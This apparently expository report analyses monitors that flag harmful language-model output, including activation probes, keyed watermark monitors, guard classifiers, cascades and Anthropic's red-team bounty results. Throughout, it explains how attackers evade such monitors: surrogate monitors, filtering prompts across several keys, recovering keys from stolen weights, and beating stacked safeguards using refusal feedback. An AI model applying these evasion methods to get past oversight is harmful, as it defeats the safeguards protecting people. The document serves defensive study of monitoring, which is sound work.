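In an invented model, each activation has three numbers that vary independently. The first has a variance of 100, and the other two each have a variance of 0.01. If two probes have weights a = (1, 3, 0) and b = (1, 0, 3), their ordinary cosine is 1/10, or 0.1, but their cosine weighted by these variances is 100/100.09, or about 0.999. Both probes give the first number the same weight and differ only in the weights they give to numbers that barely change, so on ordinary data an attacker could use one in place of the other.

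The difference could matter more under attack. Lowering the second number by 4 cuts the score from a by 12 and leaves the score from b unchanged, so an attack developed on one probe may not affect the other. It is unclear whether any prompt can move an activation that far in a dimension where it normally hardly varies. The 98% may also not carry over to harmful requests, because Ying and colleagues studied truthfulness.

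A provider could try to keep secret which of several workable directions its monitor uses. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing (2025)* reports that, in two models, new probes were still accurate after the first probes' directions were removed from the activations, so more than one direction carries the signal. But an attacker can find the other directions in the same way, then look for a prompt that gets past several probes at once.

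### A random direction trained into the model

A provider can pick a direction at random and train the model to use it to separate harmful from harmless answers, instead of looking for a direction that already does so. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) tested this on the open model Qwen2.5-7B in *Robust Safety Monitoring of Language Models via Activation Watermarking*. They published the study in March and later revised it under the title mentioned earlier, *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*. "Watermarking" refers to watermarks in generated text, hidden signals that only the holder of a key can detect.

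The method has three steps:

1. Draw a random vector w, which is the key. In so many dimensions it is almost perpendicular to every activation, so at first it carries no information about harm.
2. Fine-tune the model on harmful and harmless answers so that the activations of harmful answers point along w.
3. In use, compute the cosine between w and the activation at each token of an answer, and average the results. Flag the answer if the average exceeds a threshold that 1% of harmless answers exceed.

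The fine-tuning minimises a loss at each token:

harmful answer: D − λrc

harmless answer: D + λrc

Here c is the cosine between the activation and w. D measures how far the model's next-token predictions have moved from those of an unaltered copy, and including it discourages changes to what the model writes. The weight r rises from 0 at the token where an answer becomes harmful to 1 at the last token, so the later and usually more explicit part counts most. For a harmless answer, r rises from the first token. The constant λ sets the strength of the watermark, and a value of 5 worked best.

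With λ = 5, raising c from 0 to 0.2 at the last token of a harmful answer lowers the second term by 1, so the change reduces the total loss as long as D rises by less than 1. For harmless answers, the researchers aim to make activations perpendicular to w, but the loss keeps falling as activations move past perpendicular, towards the direction opposite w.

The key gives protection only if monitors with different keys make different mistakes. An attacker who finds a mistake under his own key then can't be sure that the provider's monitor makes it too. A random direction doesn't guarantee such unpredictable verdicts. If fine-tuning worked perfectly under two different keys, both monitors would flag every harmful answer and no others, and an attacker could learn everything he needed from either.

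One model can also carry several keys. In a separate experiment, Aremu and colleagues taught a model the personal details of 20 invented people and gave each person a different direction. When the model disclosed someone's details, the strongest signal identified the right person about 80% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The researchers also report about 80% recall at a false-positive rate of one in 10,000. But measuring a rate that low takes well over 10,000 harmless prompts, and the test sets they describe contain 100 prompts per person.

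### Four monitors under the same attacks

The study compared the keyed monitor with an ordinary probe and two downloadable 8-billion-parameter guard models, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The table gives evasion rates at a false-positive rate of 1%. In the first four rows, the attacker ignored the monitor. Three of these attacks used fixed templates, and the fourth, AutoDAN, searched automatically for prompts that the guarded model would answer. In the last row, the attacker also had a surrogate monitor to test prompts on.

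| Attack | Llama Guard | Qwen3Guard | Ordinary probe | Keyed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First template set | 64% | 61% | 33% | 46% |
| Second template set | 85% | 77% | 86% | 67% |
| Third template set | 66% | 39% | 62% | 34% |
| AutoDAN | 90% | 88% | 75% | 68% |
| AutoDAN with a surrogate | 85% | 79% | 93% | 37% |

Secrecy can't explain the keyed monitor's lead in the first four rows, because those attackers weren't trying to evade any monitor. The lead may come from training the model to separate harmful answers more clearly. The lead on AutoDAN is also less certain than it looks. The printed rates for the guards and the keyed monitor are consistent with a set of 168 harmful answers, but no whole number out of 168 gives the ordinary probe's rate, so the probe was apparently tested on a different set. With samples of roughly this size, chance could easily produce the gap between 68%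 and 75%.

On BeaverTails, the public collection that also supplied the training answers, the keyed monitor did worse than all the others. It let through 33%, about the same as Llama Guard, compared with 27% for the ordinary probe and 20% for Qwen3Guard. These seem to be percentages of all answers, not just harmful ones, because the figure with no monitor is 64% rather than 100%.

Practicing against a surrogate raised the attacker's evasion rate against only the ordinary probe, from 75% to 93%. This supports the argument that keeping a probe's direction unpublished gives little protection, since the attacker apparently learned a good deal about the real probe from the surrogate.

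The two guards seem to have withstood attacks that used a surrogate, but in both cases the surrogate was Qwen3Guard-4B, a smaller relative of one guard and unrelated to the other. A real attacker who knew which guard a provider used would download that guard instead. The attacker facing the keyed monitor knew its whole method and lacked only the key. The last row therefore compares attackers with different amounts of knowledge as well as different monitors, and it probably makes the guards look safer than they are.

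The keyed monitor's fall from 68% to 37% should also be interpreted cautiously. A useless key would explain why the surrogate didn't help the attacker, but not why it left him much worse off. Perhaps his search adapted too closely to the wrong key, or led to different answers that were easier to detect. Either way, he could have ignored the surrogate and used the plain attack. If each attacker uses whichever attack works better, the rates become 90% for Llama Guard, 88% for Qwen3Guard, 93% for the ordinary probe and 68% for the keyed monitor. The keyed monitor still does better than the others, by 20 to 25 percentage points instead of the 42 to 56 in the last row, but it misses about two thirds of the harmful answers.

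The first version of the study made stronger claims than these results support. Its introduction said that attackers without the key "cannot reliably evade detection, irrespective of their computational resources", though that version acknowledges that it proves no guarantee and that better attacks may exist. It also called the attacks in the first four rows adaptive, while the revised version calls them non-adaptive.

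Automated labels add further uncertainty. A GPT model decided which answers were harmful, so an attack that also fooled this judge would not count as a success. Another Qwen3Guard model marked where the harmful part of each training answer began. The researchers acknowledge that their results may share both models' blind spots.

### Whether an attack on one key works on another

To test the key itself, the researchers trained monitors with different keys. They built prompts against each monitor, kept those that produced harmful answers and evaded it, and tried them on the other monitors. Evasion under the matching key was 100% because they had discarded every prompt that the matching monitor caught, so this figure doesn't measure how easily an attacker with the key would succeed. Measuring that would require comparing how many candidate prompts an attacker has to try with the key and without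 it.

Under a different key, evasion ranged from 24% to 59%. An attacker with the wrong key therefore succeeds much less often, but still often enough to be useful. Some of that success doesn't depend on his surrogate, since the keyed monitor missed 34% to 68% of harmful answers even when attackers ignored it. The researchers suggest that some answers produce a weak signal under every key. In the misses they examined, the harmful content was often indirect or spread thinly through an otherwise harmless answer, and changing the key would not obviously help with either.

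The experiment tested each monitor on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. A false-positive rate of 1% therefore corresponds to two flagged harmless prompts, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 3.6%. Some of the variation between keys may come from thresholds that were slightly too strict or too loose.

An attacker could train surrogates with several keys and keep only the prompts that evade every surrogate. In the revised study's four-key test, 16 of 1,000 candidates passed this filter, and 6 of those 16 (38%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 65%) also evaded the monitor with the deployed key. The interval is so wide that using several keys may have helped greatly or not at all compared with using one.

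The result is evidence against most misses being common to all keys. If they were, nearly every prompt that had evaded several keys would have evaded another one, and even the top of the interval is well below that. The attacker could also do most of this work in private, and would need to send the provider only 16 prompts instead of 1,000.

The first version also reports attacks built on a different model, Mistral-7B, and used against the watermarked Qwen model. Their success rates were between 0.2% and 13%. These would be far better results for the monitor than any in the table if they were evasion rates of the same kind, but they can't all be. For AutoDAN, the reported rate is 0.5% and the AUROC is 0.93, whereas a monitor that missed only 0.5% of harmful answers at a false-positive rate of 1% would have an AUROC of at least 0.985. The rates probably count every attempt, including many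 that drew no harmful answer, so they are weak evidence of how well the key resisted a surrogate built on another model.

### How the key could leak

Nobody outside the provider could query the deployed monitor in these experiments. The researchers count an attack as successful only if none of the attacker's prompts raises a flag, which makes the key more useful. With the 16 prompts from the four-key test, an attacker who sent one at random would have a 38% chance of avoiding a flag. That chance would fall to 12.5% with two prompts and to under 4% with three. If the service showed him the monitor's verdict on each prompt, he could search for prompts that get past the real key without learning what it was.

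An attacker who stole a copy of the watermarked model could probably recover the key, w. If fine-tuning shifts harmful activations by p units along w and harmless ones by q units the other way, the difference between their averages grows by (p + q)w. Anyone who can read the activations could therefore estimate w by subtracting one average from the other or by training an ordinary probe. No attacker in the study had this access, so it is unclear how accurate the estimate would be. But a stronger watermark, which makes detection easier for the provider, should also make w easier to recover.

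Aremu and colleagues assume that attackers can't read activations, which limits where the method is useful. Yet they recommend it particularly for openly released models, because attackers can imitate those most closely. The recommendation can fit the assumption if a provider starts from an open model and keeps its own watermarked version private. If the provider releases the watermarked weights, the key is largely exposed.

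The model's answers might also leak information about the secret. Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026) studied this for watermarks in generated text and images in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*. They gave each of 16 simulated customers a different key and trained a classifier, without access to the keys, to identify which customer a text belonged to. The classifier was right 11% of the time with 100 labelled texts per customer and 73% of the time with up to 4,000, compared with 6% for guessing. When all the customers shared one key, or when there was no watermark, accuracy stayed near chance. Any leak from an activation watermark should be smaller, because these text watermarks deliberately change the choice of words, while fine-tuning for an activation watermark is meant to leave the words unchanged. Recognising the effects of a key is also easier than recovering the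 key itself.

### Changing the key

A provider that suspects a leak has to fine-tune the model again with a new random direction. For the model with 7 billion parameters, this took about four hours on one graphics processor, while the adaptive attack took about 14 hours. If the results across keys hold, a new key would stop between 41% and 76% of an attacker's saved prompts, and the attacker would have to search again to replace them. An ordinary probe is quicker to retrain, but the new probe may give almost the same scores as the old one.

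Each new key produces a slightly different model, so the provider has to check its quality and safety again. For a large commercial model, these checks would cost more than the computing time. Duan found that light fine-tuning often degrades existing probes, which suggests that any other activation monitors on the model would need checking too.

Some benchmark scores fell by about two percentage points in the revised study. On an instruction-following test, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 77% to 75%, while a model twice that size stayed at 82%. The first version had reported a larger drop, from 84% to 77%, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Small losses like these could matter a lot to a provider with millions of harmless users, because they would affect those users whether or not anyone was attacking the monitor.

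### A secret key for a text classifier

Aremu and colleagues attribute the guards' weakness to their lack of secret randomness, but a provider could also add randomness to a text classifier by training a private version from a random starting point on a random selection of examples. The study compared a keyed activation monitor with text guards that had no key, so it can't show how much of the advantage came from the key and how much from reading activations. A fairer test would be to train several private versions of Qwen3Guard, build attacks against one and try them on the others. If evasion fell about as much as it did between watermark keys, reading activations would explain little of the advantage.

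Choosing a random direction inside the classifier would not be enough, because its designers could rotate all the activations in the last layer, and the direction that reads them, without changing any of its verdicts. As with the watermark, the versions would have to make different mistakes. Building them on different language models would probably make their mistakes differ more than retraining the same one, but would cost more. The quality of the guarded model's answers to harmless users would not change.

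A provider could also keep several private classifiers and choose one at random for each request. Suppose there are four and an attacker's prompt gets past only one of them. If the provider always uses the same classifier, there is a 25% chance that the prompt works every time until the provider replaces that classifier. If the provider chooses again for each request, the prompt still has a 25% chance of working the first time, and a 76% chance of working at least once in five attempts if flags have no consequences. But the chance that the attacker can use it ten times without raising a flag is about one in a million.

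## Whether combining the two adds security

A provider can run two monitors on each request and combine their results, instead of picking one at random. Running a probe alongside a text classifier takes hardly more computation than running the classifier alone. Whether the pair is safer depends on how the provider combines the results and on whether attacks that get past one monitor also tend to get past the other.

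### Three combination rules

The simplest rule flags an exchange if either monitor flags it. Another averages the two scores and compares the result with a single threshold. In a cascade, the text classifier checks only exchanges with a high enough probe score, and the rest go through without a second check. Kramár and colleagues, who use a cascade for Gemini, trace the idea to a 2001 object detector whose first stage took little compute and rejected most of its inputs.

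Suppose a probe and a text classifier each miss 10% of attacks, and their failures are independent. The share that both miss is then the product of the two rates, a calculation that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to layers of security in general. The either-rule therefore misses 10% × 10%, or 1%, of attacks. The cascade catches an attack only if both monitors do, which happens 90% × 90%, or 81%, of the time, so it misses 19%.

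Now suppose an attacker finds a disguise that raises the probe's miss rate to 90% and leaves the text classifier's at 10%. The either-rule misses 9% of attacks, slightly less than the text classifier alone. The cascade misses 91%, because the probe forwards only 10% of attacks to the text classifier.

The cascade raises fewer false alarms. If each monitor flags 1% of harmless exchanges, again independently, the either-rule flags 1.99% and the cascade 0.01%. A provider could therefore loosen the cascade's thresholds to catch more attacks, so a fair comparison has to set both rules to the same false-positive rate.

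The next table does so with invented numbers. Each monitor's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless exchanges and on 4 for attacks. The two monitors' scores vary independently. Every rule flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges. In the last column, the attacker has found a disguise that makes attacks score like harmless exchanges on the probe but doesn't change their scores on the text classifier.

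| Rule | Ordinary attacks missed | Attacks missed once the probe is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier alone | 18% | 18% |
| Flag if either does | 6% | 24% |
| Average the scores | 0.5% | 60% |
| Cascade, with the probe first | 5% | 90% |

Averaging does best against ordinary attacks because random errors in the two scores partly cancel. It also catches exchanges that both monitors score as moderately suspicious but neither would flag alone. Once the attacker can fool the probe, the probe's low scores pull the average down, and the pair misses more than three times as many attacks as the text classifier would alone. The either-rule loses much less, and it does slightly worse than the text classifier alone only because each monitor needs a stricter threshold to keep the combined false alarm rate at 0.1%.

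### What a permissive first stage buys

The cascade in the table passes 10% of harmless exchanges to the text classifier, which flags 1% of those. A stricter probe threshold could pass only 1% and let the classifier flag 10% of them. Both versions have the same final false-positive rate and miss 5% of ordinary attacks. But if an attacker's disguise partly works and lowers the probe's average score from 4 to 2, the stricter version misses 63% of attacks and the one in the table misses 27%.

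A false alarm at the first stage doesn't by itself cause a refusal, so the permissive version's main drawback is the extra computation needed for the text classifier to process ten times as much text. The provider must also make the classifier flag a smaller share of harmless exchanges. If the first stage sent 10% of harmless exchanges to a classifier that still flagged 10% of them, the system would refuse 1% of harmless traffic instead of 0.1%. In practice the refusal rate could be higher still, because a legitimate question about computer security or toxic chemicals may trigger both monitors.

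Before Anthropic put a probe in its cascade, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built a cascade from two text classifiers. The first took about a third as much compute to run as the second, which was built on Claude Haiku 4.5. They set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming, and it sent about 10% of all traffic to the second stage. If running the second classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, this cascade takes 0.33 + 0.1 = 0.43 units, and the first stage uses 77% of that. Sending less traffic to the second stage could save at most 23%, but replacing the first classifier with a probe removes most of the compute.

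### Anthropic's experiments with a probe and a classifier

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their all-layer probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on about a quarter of the exchanges they had prepared for the text classifiers, and using more did not improve it. They trained the probe to reproduce the harmfulness score that a text classifier built on Sonnet 4 gave each exchange, although harmful-or-harmless labels worked about as well.

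The researchers tested the monitors on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had not been used to train any classifier. They set every monitor to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, which nearly matched the classifier built on Haiku 4.5. The share of harmful answers that got past the probe was probably higher, because some of the 7,000 attempts presumably drew no harmful answer. Attacks succeeded more often when the probe read fewer layers, or when the researchers left out either the averaging over 16 tokens in training or the extra weight on the most suspicious positions.

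Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier let through far fewer attacks than using either alone. Averaging the Haiku classifier with a smaller text classifier brought only a modest gain. The researchers explain the difference by how similarly the monitors rank the same attempts by suspiciousness. The probe's rankings correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the smaller text classifier's did.

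In the bell-curve example, averaging two independent scores cuts misses from 18% to 0.5%. If the random parts of the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts misses only to 6%, and with a correlation of 0.8, only to 13%.

The researchers tuned each pair's weights on the test set, which makes all the ensembles look somewhat better than they would on new attacks. But for the probe and the Haiku classifier, equal weights, the natural first choice, were already close to the best, so the tuning probably explains little of that pair's advantage.

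It is less clear that the advantage comes from reading activations. The probe uses Sonnet 4's activations, while the Haiku classifier runs on a different, smaller model. A text classifier built on Sonnet 4 might also have ranked the attempts differently from the Haiku one. The researchers used such a classifier to score the probe's training examples, but they report no ensemble that includes it. The red-teamers were also probably facing text classifiers, and if so, the test favours adding any other kind of monitor, for the same reason as in Anthropic's 2025 study.

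The paper also tested a probe-first cascade. When the probe's score was high enough, the cascade ran the Haiku classifier and averaged the two scores. Otherwise it used the probe alone. On the same attacks, the cascade let fewer through than the Haiku classifier did when it read everything, at about a hundredth of the cost. The paper gives no results for the either-rule, which holds up best in the invented example when the attacker can fool the probe.

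### The production design

The system that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 combines a cascade with an average. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model is answering. If the score passes a threshold, a text classifier built on Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran this system on real traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which records decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%. The second check would therefore have cleared more than 99% of the escalated exchanges, so the probe's threshold was permissive in the sense described above. The system needed about an eighth of the computation of the cascade with two text classifiers. This is expected, since the first stage uses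 almost no computation and the second processes 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%.

In this design, the probe's score determines whether the text classifier reads an exchange, and it also has more than half the weight in the final score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system escalates any exchange with a probe score above 1 and refuses it if the final score is above 3. An attack that scores 2 on the probe and 5 on the classifier gets a final score of 3.35, and the system refuses it. If the attacker lowers the probe's score to 1.2, the classifier still reads the exchange and scores it 5, but the final score falls to 2.91 and the answer goes through. Refusing whenever the classifier alone was confident would close this gap but cause more false alarms.

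Attacks that never reach the classifier are a larger risk. A provider could reduce this risk by also sending the classifier a random 1% of the exchanges that the probe passes. If the classifier caught 90% of the attacks it checked, someone who got 100 attacks past the probe would have about a 60% chance of raising at least one flag. That would do little to deter someone who wants a single answer, but it would make a universal jailbreak risky to keep using.

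### Why two monitors fail together

These calculations overstate the benefit of combining monitors if some attacks are hard for every monitor. Suppose one attack in ten is hard, each monitor misses 91% of the hard attacks and 1% of the others, and their errors are independent within each group. Each monitor still misses 10% of attacks overall, but both miss 8.3%, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were independent across all attacks. An attacker who works out which attacks are hard and sends only those gets past both monitors 83% of the time.

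Software engineers met this problem when they tried to improve reliability by having several teams write the same program. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson tested such programs and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training have trouble with the same things. Anthropic's probe and text classifiers were trained on the same collection of exchanges, so they may also share gaps. *Agentic Security* (2026) shows that, in the extreme case, the second stage of a cascade adds nothing if it always repeats the first stage's mistakes.

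Shared failures are hard to measure in good monitors. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven safeguards against one adaptive attacker. According to *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), the seven included a safety classifier and two probes. With a weakly protected model, the safety classifier stopped 96% of the attacked prompts, leaving too few failures to tell whether they coincided with those of the other safeguards. The study therefore provides the least evidence about pairing a probe with a good text classifier, the combination providers use.

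### Attacks aimed at one monitor

An attacker who targets one monitor may barely affect the other. Wen, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), using prompt injection on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They compared a probe on layer 24 with a downloadable text classifier from Protect AI, allowing each a false-positive rate of 5%. The attacker had full access to the model and the probe, and searched for a single change that would work on many injections.

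| | Caught before the attack | Caught after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with a known layer | 100% | 47.5% |
| Text classifier | 62.5% | 60% |

The attack on the probe hardly affected the text classifier, as supporters of separate weights would predict. Flagging whatever either monitor caught would still have stopped at least 60% of the injections from going undetected, and 79% if the monitors' misses were independent. Flagging only what both caught, as a cascade does, would have detected about 29% on the same assumption. These percentages are rough, since they are consistent with a test set of only 40 injections.

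The text classifier's performance did not drop because the attacks were not designed to fool it. When Nasr and colleagues tested adaptive attacks against a filter from the same company, the attacks succeeded 90% of the time with Gemini as the protected model. Wen and colleagues did not attack both monitors at once, and they recommend using the probe as an additional signal rather than as a defence on its own.

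Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested alarms that go off when a text classifier's scores begin to differ from their usual pattern. A new kind of attack should trigger such an alarm unless it makes the scores look normal. Leong tested an alarm on one small classifier's own scores, using 22 harmful inputs that an attacker with full access to the classifier had altered until it scored them as safe. The alarm missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

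Llama Guard, which the attacker had not targeted, gave the same inputs an average score of 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for harmless traffic. It scored 18 of the 22 above 0.5. But the alarm on Llama Guard's scores went off in only 14 of 40 runs, all drawn from the same 22 inputs. The test software also cut the altered part off four of the inputs, so only the other 18 showed whether the attack carried over.

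These Llama Guard scores may be due to the underlying harmful request rather than the alterations. In a separate test with 50 altered inputs, some alterations lowered the score, for example from about 0.99 to 0.81, but none changed the verdict from harmful to safe.

Leong then repeated the experiment with 49 inputs that the targeted classifier scored as safe after the attack. This time, an input set off the alarm if a second classifier and the targeted one disagreed about it more than they did about 95% of clean inputs. Llama Guard caught 37 of the 49, and a classifier from the same family as the targeted one caught 46. Using both caught 48, but could have raised the false alarm rate from 5% of clean inputs to almost 10%. Leong also asked GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model, to rate each input. It offered a better balance between detection and false alarms, flagging 41 of the 49 and only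 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts.

The classifier from the same family did best. Leong found no clear sign that monitors must have different designs to expose each other's failures. The feature the monitors shared was that the attacker had not prepared for them.

### An attacker who targets both

Leong also tested an attacker who had the weights of two text classifiers and tried to fool both together. After the attack, 11 of 20 inputs got past both. The classifiers had both flagged only 13 of the 20 before the attack, so those 13 are the better measure. The attacker got 6 of them (46%) past both classifiers. An attacker who targeted only one classifier got 1 of 6 inputs past both.

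The samples are tiny, and the two classifiers were versions of the same model saved at different points in its training. A probe and a text classifier should have less in common, which would make the attacker's job harder. But Leong warns that the search was imperfect and that a better one might succeed more often. The result shows that a second monitor's protection can shrink a lot once the attacker includes it in the search, but it doesn't measure how much protection would be lost with a probe and a text classifier.

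Even if the two monitors' errors were completely independent, some prompts would still get past both, though fewer than get past either one alone. If each monitor misses one in ten of an attacker's candidate prompts, he needs about 10 candidates on average to beat one monitor and 100 to beat both. With private copies of the model and both monitors, he can test 100 candidates quickly without anyone noticing. Against a deployed system that flags a prompt when either monitor does, he would raise 99 flags on average before his first success. A second monitor therefore adds far more security when its weights are secret and the provider acts on flags.

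### Hiding which monitor objected

This advantage depends on the attacker having to beat both monitors at once. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, showed that attackers can defeat a series of safeguards one at a time if they can tell which one stopped them, even when ordinary attacks on the whole series fail. Their advice to providers is to hide that information:

- Make all refusals look alike, whether they come from a classifier or from the guarded model. The guarded model could write the refusal in both cases.
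- Run the remaining checks even after one has flagged a request, so that the response time doesn't reveal which check it was.
- Keep tight control over the safeguard models, and don't offer them or close relatives as downloads or moderation services.
- Make the safeguards different from any public model that an attacker could practise on, by training them on private data or starting from an unpublished model.

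Running every check after a flag adds little compute overall because flags are rare. Hiding the probe's decision in a cascade is harder. If the text classifier delays the answers it reads, an attacker can learn from the delay that his prompt scored high on the probe, even when the system lets the answer through. To prevent this, the provider would have to delay every answer by the same amount or run the classifier while the answer streams.

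Each added component can also fail. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found during development that bugs in the surrounding software could be as effective as a jailbreak. Leong asked three reasoning models, which write out hidden working before they answer, to rate prompts within a 16-token limit. Each model used all 16 tokens on the working and returned no score in any of its 100 trials. A cascade that treated a missing score as "harmless" would have let through everything it escalated to them. Attacks are also more likely than ordinary requests to trigger this failure. One of the models, OpenAI's o3, needed about 46 tokens to return a score half the time for simple harmless prompts, but about 117 for altered harmful ones.

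## What red-team tests of deployed filters show

Anthropic discovered some of those software bugs because it pays outsiders to attack its systems. In this kind of red-teaming, people attack the guarded model, its monitors and the connecting software all at once, and they can change their approach after every failure. This makes red-teaming more realistic than testing with a saved set of prompts, but successes are too rare to support precise comparisons.

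### How a campaign works

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues gave their testers access to the guarded model through its API. The testers could see its answers and refusals but had no copy of the classifiers, so they had only yes-or-no feedback to work with. Their results don't directly show how well the filters would stop an attacker who knows a probe's layer and direction.

The testers received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and had to find one strategy that drew detailed answers to all of them. Language models graded each answer against a rubric. An answer passed if it met at least half as many of the rubric's criteria as an unguarded model's answer did.

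The researchers call a strategy a high-risk vulnerability if it passes on at least six of the eight questions. A strategy that draws complete answers to only five doesn't count, though those answers could do harm. A system with no high-risk vulnerabilities could therefore still have let harmful answers through.

Testers earned more for each additional question they answered, up to a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. Because some campaigns received far more attempts than others, the researchers compare systems by high-risk vulnerabilities per query. They count only queries from testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who used the free access for other purposes.

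Under this rule, the reported rate depends partly on how readily the monitor flags, because that affects which testers pass the 5% mark. Suppose testers find five vulnerabilities in each of two systems with the same effort, but one system flags more readily, so that 500,000 queries count instead of 400,000. The reported rate for that system is 10 vulnerabilities per million queries, while the rate for the other is 12.5.

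### Four systems and 21 vulnerabilities

Anthropic ran red-team campaigns against four successive systems, and only the last included a probe. The counts in the table come from the researchers. The 95% intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming that each query is an independent chance of finding a vulnerability.

| System | Guarded model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries (95% interval) |
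|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) |
| Cascade with a probe first | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) |

Four of the 13 strategies that beat the oldest system got answers to all eight questions, and by the testers' own estimates they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one strategy got all eight answers from the system with the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. No tester in the bounty program got all eight from either cascade. The five vulnerabilities in the cascade of text classifiers took an average of 33 hours to find, and the single one in the system with a probe took 30 hours.

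Cunningham, Wei and colleagues point out that 30 hours is the longest of the four systems' minimum discovery times. But a minimum tends to be shorter when there are more discoveries. If discovery times followed an exponential distribution, a common pattern for random waiting times, with an average of 30 hours for every system, the minimum would average 2.3 hours for a system with 13 discoveries, 6 hours for one with five and 30 hours for one with a single discovery, even though all the systems were equally hard to beat. Total effort is more informative. The researchers estimate from their logs that testers spent 1,736 hours on the system with a probe and found one vulnerability.

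### How much the counts can support

The rate for the newest system is 3.7 times lower than the rate for the oldest, but chance could explain the difference. If the true rates were equal, each of the 14 vulnerabilities found in these two systems would have had a probability of 198/893, or 22.2%, of turning up in the newest one. The chance that at most one of them did is

0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.030 + 0.119 = 0.149

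This is the one-sided p-value. Researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they call a difference real.

Comparing the two cascades is a better way to judge the probe, since Anthropic tested both under the same revised rules. The same calculation gives a p-value of 0.51, meaning that if the cascades were equally secure, a result at least this favourable to the probe would occur about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, Anthropic would need about six million queries against each cascade, roughly ten times as many as it had for the larger campaign.

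The evidence for reading prompts and answers together is somewhat stronger. The three systems that did so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the system that read them separately (p = 0.045). However, grouping the systems this way after seeing the counts makes the result look more convincing than it is. The later systems also used newer classifiers.

Finding no strategy that answered all eight questions is also weak evidence. Testers found four such strategies in 695,000 queries against the oldest system. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 on average, and none about a third of the time.

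All these calculations probably understate the uncertainty, because the queries are not independent. One tester may send thousands of variations on an idea, and a few skilled people may make most of the discoveries.

The tests also changed between the second and third campaigns. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid less for strategies that answered fewer questions and added a bonus for especially detailed answers. It also gave testers sample questions with their rubrics and removed the credit allowance that had limited their attempts. Most of these changes probably helped the testers, so the test may have been harder for the later systems, though the new questions could have made it harder or easier.

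The guarded model also changed, but the researchers doubt that this mattered much, because their earlier work found that security depended mainly on the classifiers. The cascade with a probe would have refused 0.050% of real traffic, while the one with two text classifiers refused 0.036%, so a stricter threshold could account for some of any improvement. A lenient threshold doesn't explain the oldest system's poor result, because that system refused the most traffic, 0.073%.

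A footnote in the paper shows how much results depend on who is testing. Participants in the bounty program sent 569,000 queries to the cascade of text classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the same cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. Outside organisations also tested various versions of Anthropic's system, but the paper doesn't report their results for the version with a probe separately.

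### What a refusal tells an attacker

A refusal gives an attacker some information even if he never sees a score. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and less if he can predict it. If a system flags 99% of his attempts, each answer gives him on average only

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

A strong monitor reveals little per attempt, but an attacker who makes many attempts can still benefit from the feedback. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (Blandfort and Graham, 2025), GPT-5 wrote high-stakes conversations that a probe was meant to flag. The probe missed 8% of them in the first batch but 64% in the second half of the test, after GPT-5 had received feedback. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that an automated attack with only yes-or-no feedback found universal jailbreaks for deployed Anthropic and OpenAI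 classifiers after about 660,000 and 800,000 queries, respectively. The attack used accounts exempt from bans, and the paper recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests.

Providers sometimes give this feedback openly. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, the company notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The notice lets honest users know why a weaker model answered, but it also lets attackers know that a classifier stopped them. Without the notice, attackers would have to guess, because the model can also refuse requests itself.

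### Defences that cover more than one request

A provider can slow repeated attempts by limiting each account's requests. At 1,000 requests a day, 660,000 queries would take one account almost two years. With 100 accounts, they would take less than a week. The limit works only if new accounts are hard to get or the provider can tell which accounts belong to the same person.

Reviewing accounts that collect many flags separates attackers from most ordinary users very well. Suppose the system wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests. A harmless user who sends 1,000 requests will get half a flag on average, and if the errors are independent, the chance of getting five or more is about 1 in 6,000. An attacker who gets flagged 99% of the time will usually reach five flags on the fifth attempt.

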